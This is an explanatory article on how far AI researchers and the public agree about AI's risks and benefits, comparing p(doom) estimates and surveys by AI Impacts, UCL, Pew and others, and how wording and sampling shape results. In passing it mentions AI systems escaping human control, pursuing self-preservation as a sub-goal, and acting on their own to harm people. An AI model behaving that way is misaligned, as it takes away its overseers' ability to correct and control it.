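# How far AI experts agree about risks and benefits, and why they seem to disagree more

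## What would count as agreement among AI experts?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree openly about how dangerous the technology is. Many state their view as a p(doom), an informal term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Published figures cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for research behind modern AI, at 0%, though LeCun calls any such number a wild guess.

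AI experts agree much more on other claims. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists and found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers and found that fewer than 1% thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. Both results are compatible with the scattered p(doom) figures because the questions and respondents differ.

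Consensus means that a large majority of a defined group, though not necessarily everyone, agrees on a stated claim. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That finding alone does not establish consensus, because "more than half" could describe a nearly even split. Actual disagreement is the measured spread of views within a group, while perceived disagreement is how far apart people believe those views are. Measuring perceived disagreement requires separate questions about what people think others think.

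### Who is an expert

An AI expert is a person whose work gives them relevant knowledge of AI, but studies differ on who qualifies. O'Donovan and colleagues contacted people who had recently published AI papers, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other sciences. Field required a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or one accepted paper. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wanted people who know about AI's harms, so they included policy advisers and governance specialists with two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, an ongoing forecasting project, has over 330 computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts (Forecasting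 Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*).

A survey's results can depend on which experts it includes. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The exact gap means little because there were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, but a survey with more safety researchers would have found experts more worried overall.

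Yampolskiy argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that being skilled at developing AI does not make someone an expert in AI safety, much as a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Field's data give this some support. They show that 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final goals. Safety researchers, in turn, knew some standard machine-learning concepts less well than their colleagues did.

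Forecasting AI's effects takes more than technical expertise. Whether AI causes mass unemployment depends partly on what the systems can do, which their builders know well. It also depends on prices, laws, managers' decisions and the jobs that people create in response, which people don't learn about by training models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI authors in 2023, cautions that its participants have no known special skill at forecasting, though their familiarity with the technology still makes their guesses informative. Saeri and colleagues chose risk specialists because telling 24 kinds of risk apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack, and accepted that the resulting probabilities might be less accurate.

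### Five things to disagree about

Two experts who reach opposite conclusions may disagree about any of several kinds of premise. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of podcast arguments, sorts premises into five types, and the examples below mostly follow that scheme.

| Type of disagreement | An AI example | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Can the systems in use today escape human control? | Collecting data |
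| Forecast | Will new capabilities arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? | New evidence as time passes |
| Cause | Would a large number of well-behaved AI systems make one system's failure recoverable? | Research and critical tests |
| Definition | Does a permanent loss of control count as "doom" if everyone survives? | Translating between uses of a word |
| Value | If automation helps people on average, does society owe urgent action to those it harms? | Negotiation or compromise |

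The last row is a value dispute, a disagreement that would remain if both sides accepted the same facts and forecasts. Real survey questions often mix these types of disagreement. In Field's survey, 42% agreed with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". That result doesn't show whether people who rejected the statement did so because they expect AGI soon (a forecast), because they have a modest idea of what AGI is (a definition), or because they think that even distant dangers deserve attention now (a value).

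AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but studies define it more precisely in very different ways. Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a broader test, requiring a system to be on sale, to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that outperformed the best scientists but was very expensive to run would pass Field's test and fail this one. Two people could therefore give dates for AGI that are decades apart while expecting the same future.

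P(doom) has the same problem, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts give no time span. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic was unusually specific, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reports this estimate, but disagrees with it, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Without a time span, "10%" could mean a 10% chance per decade or a 10% chance over a century. A 10% chance that recurred every decade would compound to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

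Even one person's estimate can vary. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate as about 50%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reproduces a 2024 quotation in which he puts it above 50%. Hinton has also said that anyone giving such estimates is reporting a gut feeling.

### How researchers measure agreement

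Surveys reach the most people, but their main weakness is that those who reply may not be representative. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 usable answers come to about 4% of those invited. If worried or enthusiastic researchers were more likely to reply, a large sample would not remove the bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists two further problems, which are that answers can depend on how a question is worded and that people tend to give estimates close to a number they have just seen (anchoring). O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe because they think it masks the uncertainty and variety of researchers' views. They instead asked each person what worries them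 most. But a researcher who sees a serious chance of extinction and worries more about misuse is then not counted as concerned about extinction.

A Delphi study is a survey in rounds, in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After each, their 272 participants received charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them. This can clear up disagreements that came only from misreading a definition, so those that remain are more likely to be real. The researchers also defined agreement in advance for ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. At least 90% of answers on a five-point scale had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly.

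They judged that the remaining disputes about vulnerability were mostly factual and those about responsibility mostly normative. More data could show how exposed a group is, but not how responsible the companies that supply computing power should be for harm caused by someone else's system. Researchers can also use a Delphi study to find disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used the first of two rounds with 29 European experts to identify the questions that divided them most, then graded consensus as high, medium or low. With only 29 participants, the study is better for identifying the positions experts hold than for estimating how many hold each one.

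Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results means that people changed their minds, not that the sample changed. In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast, on a ten-level scale, how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. Panels can also score members' accuracy on questions that will soon have answers, though they can't yet do so for forecasts about 2040.

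Signed statements are a cruder measure of agreement. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed the sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatures establish the minimum number of people willing to endorse those words in public, but nobody knows how many others read the statement and declined. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could also sign as honestly as someone with a p(doom) of 90%. Assessment reports, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, review the published evidence and state what their authors think it supports. According to Axios, the 2026 edition judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Such reports are good at showing what is settled, but they don't show how many experts agree, and wording that a whole group of authors can accept may conceal how strongly some of them would have put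 it.

### Median, mean and spread

Suppose five experts put the probability of some catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by five, is 15.6%. A journalist could accurately report either number as the view of the typical or average expert, and could add that two of the five put the probability at 20% or more.

Neither the median nor the mean shows how spread out the answers are. Five other experts who answered 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 59% would have the same median and mean, even though four of them nearly agree and the fifth is far higher. One extreme answer can also shift the mean considerably. If the highest answer in the first group rose from 50% to 90%, the mean would rise to 23.6% while the median stayed at 5%.

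Quartiles help measure agreement because they show the range of the middle half of the answers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote quartiles from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The AI experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them were at or below 1%.

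Some of the spread in expert forecasts reflects each expert's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between experts. Two experts who both think a breakthrough could come at any time between 2035 and 2070 are unsure when it will come, but they agree with each other. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated uncertainty from disagreement and found that each accounts for about half of the total variation in their experts' forecasts.

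### Climate science, and what missing consensus means

People often compare AI with climate science, where Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, measured near-unanimity. They rated a sample of 3,000 papers by their abstracts and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. Their finding concerns the cause of a change already under way, and scientists have been testing hypotheses about what controls the climate since the 1800s. Lynas and colleagues also counted papers, whereas the AI studies mostly poll people. The climate counterpart of a p(doom) survey would be a poll of climatologists on the chance that warming destroys civilisation by 2100, which the 99% figure does not measure. A claim about what present AI systems can do would be a fairer comparison.

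Still, nothing like the climate result exists for AI catastrophe, and people draw opposite conclusions from its absence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its online supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, treats the lack of consensus as a sign that the field is immature. The supplement argues that immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who still disputed the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, but that AI companies keep making more capable systems without understanding how they work internally, so ignorance no longer prevents the danger. It concedes that expert disagreement does not prove the book's thesis.

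Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard the estimates because they are so scattered. Forecasters can justify a probability using similar past events or, as astronomers do for asteroid risk, a physical model, but neither exists for human extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, which a good record on other questions cannot validate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better, so anyone who habitually exaggerates tiny risks would go undetected. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stated probabilities at least let others check who has been right about AI progress. That is a fair defence of short-range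 forecasts, but it does not apply to the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

Their objection applies to a confident 0% as much as to a confident 99%, though they also give reasons to suspect that the published estimates run high. A reader can therefore discount the numbers without concluding that the risk is small. Similarly, the immaturity argument can justify caution about building systems that nobody understands, but it doesn't establish how likely disaster is.

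## Do AI researchers think the benefits outweigh the risks, and does the public agree?

Most AI researchers think that AI's benefits at least match its risks, and the public is less likely to agree. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked 4,260 researchers about this in June and July 2024, in what is probably the largest survey of the field. 87% thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, while 9% thought the risks are greater. In the 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public that they used for comparison, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%.

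The 87% includes both people who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks and people who think the two are about equal, so it is not the share of optimists. The public figures also leave out the 15% who gave neither answer, presumably mostly because they didn't know. Among those who took a view, 91% of researchers and 67% of the public think the benefits at least equal the risks, a gap of 24 points rather than 30.

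Researchers and the public differed most over whether AI would do any good. In the public survey, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, a view that almost no researcher shared. The two groups differed much less over harms. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to select ways AI could make people's lives worse, the top three were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three the public had chosen. For fourth place, the public chose worse customer service and researchers chose reduced social interaction.

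### What worries researchers most

Researchers and the public chose those harms from a ready-made list, so some of their agreement may come from the list itself. The UCL team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. They sorted these by hand into 51 categories. An answer that raised several worries could go into as many as three categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

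No single worry dominated. Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or others, was the most common at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. About 5% worried about hype. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control, was at 4.0%, the same as privacy. Existential risk was at 3.4%, or roughly 126 people, which the team rounds to 3%.

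O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers lie mainly in how people use it. The low figure for existential risk is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because it depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Separate categories covered superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together with alignment and existential risk, these make up as much as 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use. But combining the categories for problems with people's use of AI raises their share too, with nearly 25% of answers mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers in 2024 were therefore about twice as likely to name a problem with people's use of AI as a problem with powerful systems themselves.

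Some of the disagreement about dangers also reflects different expectations about where the technology is heading. About half of researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%), and researchers in companies were somewhat more likely than others to name jobs.

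The survey's biggest limitation is its age. The 87% is best treated as a record of opinion between 20 June and 22 July 2024, when the researchers answered, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. Executives have also changed their public positions. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of companies that build the most advanced models are now calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Researchers may have become more worried as well. In the 2026 survey mentioned earlier, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work, though that survey asked a different question of different people.

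The sample has weaknesses besides the low response rate of 7.6%. The survey was only in English, 81% of respondents were men, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations, although companies do much of the leading work. The researchers came from 92 countries, while the comparison group was British. However, the team found that UK-based researchers did not answer substantially differently on any major issue, so this mismatch is less serious than the other problems.

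### Seeing high risks and high benefits at once

Asking people whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks doesn't show how large they expect either to be. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and put millions out of work may answer "balanced", and someone who expects it to do very little of either may give the same answer. Researchers have to ask about risks and benefits separately to tell these views apart.

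Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard did this in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), using a survey of 2,352 AI scientists at American institutions. Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring various benefits, such as a stronger economy or better health, and various harms, such as greater inequality or lost jobs. Bao and her co-authors then used a statistical method that groups people whose patterns of answers are similar. Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, had earlier sorted 2,700 Americans by their views of risks and benefits in a similar way. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise how the scientists in the 2025 study compared with the public:

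| Group | What its members expect | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | High benefits, lower risks | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Middling risks and benefits | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low risks and benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was the ambivalent one. Scientists and the public differed more over benefits than over risks. High benefits were expected by 61.5% of scientists but only 25.6% of the public, while 50.4% of scientists and 46.5% of the public expected high risks.

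Sorting AI scientists into optimists and pessimists hides how many are ambivalent. Counting all the ambivalent scientists as optimists would put optimists ahead by 61.5% to 9.5%, while counting them all as pessimists would put pessimists ahead by 50.4% to 20.6%. A journalist could therefore use the same answers to report that AI scientists are mostly hopeful or that they are mostly afraid. An ambivalent scientist can also support both more spending on AI and stricter rules for it without contradiction.

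The exact shares are uncertain, partly because the boundaries between groups depend on the statistical model. A person just below the line for "high" risk differs little from a person just above it. About 8% of the scientists invited took part, a response rate similar to the UCL survey's. They answered in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the study is better evidence that ambivalence was common than that 41% of AI scientists are ambivalent today.

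### Scientists who use AI

People who build or study AI are a small minority of scientists. In the UCL sample, 75% said their job mostly involved AI. Surveys of scientists who only use AI, such as chemists who write code with a chatbot, often ask about something narrower than AI's effect on society.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered their survey, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, mostly because it helps them finish research tasks faster. But the respondents had all signed up for the product, and the study comes from OpenAI, which sells it. The result is also a forecast about research speed, so a scientist who is sure that AI will speed up chemistry could still think its overall risks outweigh its benefits.

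Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for a project by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nearly half used AI every day, and respondents reported saving almost seven hours a week. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output.

Scientists express more worry when asked about the future of science. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) reports on an American Institute of Physics survey in which physical scientists were most concerned about shrinking federal research funding, with AI and public trust in science the next leading worries. These results are compatible with the 98%, since a physicist may welcome a tool that saves a day's work each week and still worry about what it will do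 to the profession. Whether scientists are optimistic about AI can therefore depend on whether they are asked about their own work or AI's wider effects.

### How American experts and the American public compare

The UCL team compared researchers from around the world with the public in one country. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, made a closer comparison by asking AI experts and the public in the United States many of the same questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. They found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

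| View | AI experts | US adults | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | 20 |
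| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% | 2 |
| More concerned that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% | about 4 |

The largest gaps between experts and the public all concern benefits. Public uncertainty explains part of the difference, since a third of US adults were not sure whether AI would help or harm them personally. Still, 43% expected harm, compared with 15% of experts. Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to have a positive effect on elections, and few in either group expected it to improve news.

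Jobs are the main exception to the agreement about harms. The public was more concerned than experts about job loss and more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years (64% against 39%). Yet the two groups often agreed about particular occupations. About three-quarters of each expected fewer cashiers, and about half or more of each expected fewer journalists, software engineers and factory workers. But 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. An expert can expect AI to eliminate many existing jobs without expecting fewer jobs overall, if new kinds of work replace them. Whether new work will replace those jobs is largely a question about the economy, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

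Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women thought AI was likely to have a positive effect on the country. If the sample had included equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% rather than 56%, still almost three times the public's 17%. Pew did not weight the expert answers to match the wider profession because nobody has reliable figures for who belongs to it, so the expert percentages describe only the people who replied.

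Both the public and the experts tended to worry that AI regulation would be too weak. About 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Confidence in companies differed more between experts with different employers than between experts and the public. Among experts at universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked for one. People who worry about weak regulation may still disagree about which rules they would accept, and experts' support for particular rules varies.

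The UCL survey also found that researchers accept some limits on their own field. Two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academic researchers, 47% thought companies should need explicit permission from the original creator, as did 43% of industry researchers and, in another survey, 37% of the UK public. A quarter of the public answered "don't know", so the difference almost disappears among people with a view. Researchers cared less than the British public about whether AI systems can explain their decisions, perhaps because they are more used to relying on systems that cannot.

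### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Experts and the public can agree about which harms matter but disagree about how serious they are. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tested this with 71 short scenarios, ranging from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 randomly chosen scenarios. Participants rated on six-point scales how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

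The experts expected more of the developments to happen than the public did, and rated them as less risky, more useful and better overall. The two groups therefore disagree about risks as well as benefits. A researcher and a member of the public may both rank disinformation as the greatest risk, while the researcher thinks it less dangerous.

Brauner and colleagues then examined how people's ratings of risk and benefit related to their overall verdicts. Risk had half as much weight as benefit for the public, and a third as much for the experts. If a new use of AI seemed one point riskier than another but also one point more useful, both groups would tend to rate it more favourably overall, the experts by a larger margin. People with similar worries can therefore reach very different verdicts on AI if they expect different benefits.

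These results are a better guide to the general pattern than to any one scenario, because each of the 119 experts rated only 15 scenarios, leaving about 25 expert ratings per scenario on average. The experts were also academics, so the results may not hold for people who build AI in companies. In Pew's survey, that group had more confidence in those companies than academics did.

### American opinion in 2026

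Americans, especially young adults, have become warier of AI since Pew's comparison. In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. When Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026, those under 30 were the most likely to say that AI would harm both society and themselves, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026).

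Recent polls give little support to the idea, sometimes held by researchers, that the public would feel better about AI if it knew the technology better. Gallup found that familiarity with AI and negative views of it had both risen in every age group. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it worsened. These are changes in overall figures, so they don't prove that using AI makes anyone dislike it. But if unfamiliarity were the main reason for the gap between experts and the public, the spread of chatbots should have begun to close it.

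Views about the pace of AI have been steadier during 2026. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. An Economist/YouGov (2026) poll in late May found that majorities in both parties and among independents considered AI's advance too quick, including 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans.

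Most Americans who want AI to slow down do not want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reported a poll in September 2026, found the public hopeful about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. It also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In the UCL survey, 3.4% of researchers named existential risk. These results can't show that the public is now more worried than researchers about losing control of AI, because the CBS poll counted everyone who had the worry, while the UCL survey counted only those who put it first. The researchers had also answered more than two years earlier.

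In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting technological innovation.

These polls don't include AI experts, so they can't show whether the gap between experts and the public has grown since 2024. In the 2024 surveys, experts expected far greater benefits than the public did for themselves, for working life and for the country. The two groups mostly agreed on which harms deserve attention, and both were concerned about false information, misuse of data and biased decisions. They disagreed most clearly about jobs, which remain one of the public's main priorities.

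## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

Most AI researchers think advanced AI is more likely to turn out well than badly, but the typical researcher sees about a 5% chance that it will lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Katja Grace and eight co-authors describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025. The 5% is a median, and 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the probability at 10% or more.

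AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions since 2016 and ran another round in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but the 2023 round still seems to be the latest with published results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared 241 AI models' answers to the extinction question with those researchers gave in 2023. The published results therefore predate three years of rapid progress.

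### How AI Impacts reached researchers

AI Impacts wanted the views of active researchers, including those who rarely think about catastrophe. It identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. About 14% finished the survey, whereas about 4% of the researchers invited to the UCL survey gave usable answers.

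To avoid hearing mainly from worried researchers, the team paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. A trial had shown that payment raised the response rate substantially. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so some recipients could have guessed that risk would come up.

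Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply, but this probably made little difference to the results, since 59% of those who did reply gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. People who had studied in Asia replied slightly less often than others. Their median probability for extinction or a similar outcome was 10%, compared with 5% for people who had studied in Europe or North America, so a more representative sample would have been slightly more worried on this measure.

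About 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, and on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried.

People with a special interest in AI risk do not account for the result either. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had thought about them little or very little.

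### Four versions of the question

Every participant answered a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

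| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Probability that human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 51% |

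"Extinction or similar" is short for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the 5% also covers outcomes in which humans survive. AI Impacts accepts that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and some respondents' written comments suggest they had other disasters in mind.

The answers about loss of control are inconsistent with the others. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the people asked the narrower question gave higher probabilities. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the difference probably comes from the wording. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

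The median probability that researchers give to extremely bad outcomes has been 5% in every published survey round since 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Over the same period, researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner. The median probability for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

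### Many of those who see a serious risk are optimists

In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents were "net optimists", meaning they thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

Of all respondents, 68% were optimists, and 48% of those optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That is about 33% of all respondents. In total, 58% of respondents saw at least that much risk, so more than half of those who saw it were optimists.

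A researcher might divide the 100% like this: 15% extremely good, 40% good, 20% neutral, 15% bad and 10% extremely bad. This person thinks a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one and has a p(doom) of around 10%.

Researchers don't split into two camps on other questions either. Seventy percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016, so many optimists must have wanted this too. But 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently took the risk seriously while thinking much of the public worry about it was misinformed.

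Researchers were split over what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In the 2026 survey that Sandle reported, a majority favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work, which may reflect a change of opinion since 2023.

### Every task by 2047, but every job only by 2116

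Wording had its largest effect in the survey on estimates of when machines will outperform people. Some respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Those asked about every *occupation* instead gave a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because people answering both questions were told to consider only what would be feasible. A gap of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

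Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the survey led the two groups to the question differently. Before giving a date for all occupations, one group had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Also, only the group asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

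The forecasts also depend on the form in which participants answer. Half of them gave the number of years until an event reached a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and their answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years. The other half estimated its probability by fixed dates, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. It also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then pool the curves, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains.

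If wording can shift a predicted date by 69 years, it could also affect estimates of extinction risk. The medians for AI Impacts' four questions were all 5% or 10%. That consistency is reassuring, but the questions are very similar. AI Impacts discusses an experiment that changed the format much more. Researchers gave members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

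Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean something so tiny. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would probably enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant a minute fraction of 1%. These are good reasons to reject the most extreme correction, but they don't show that AI researchers would give the same answers in the other format. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would show how much the format affects their estimates.

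### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

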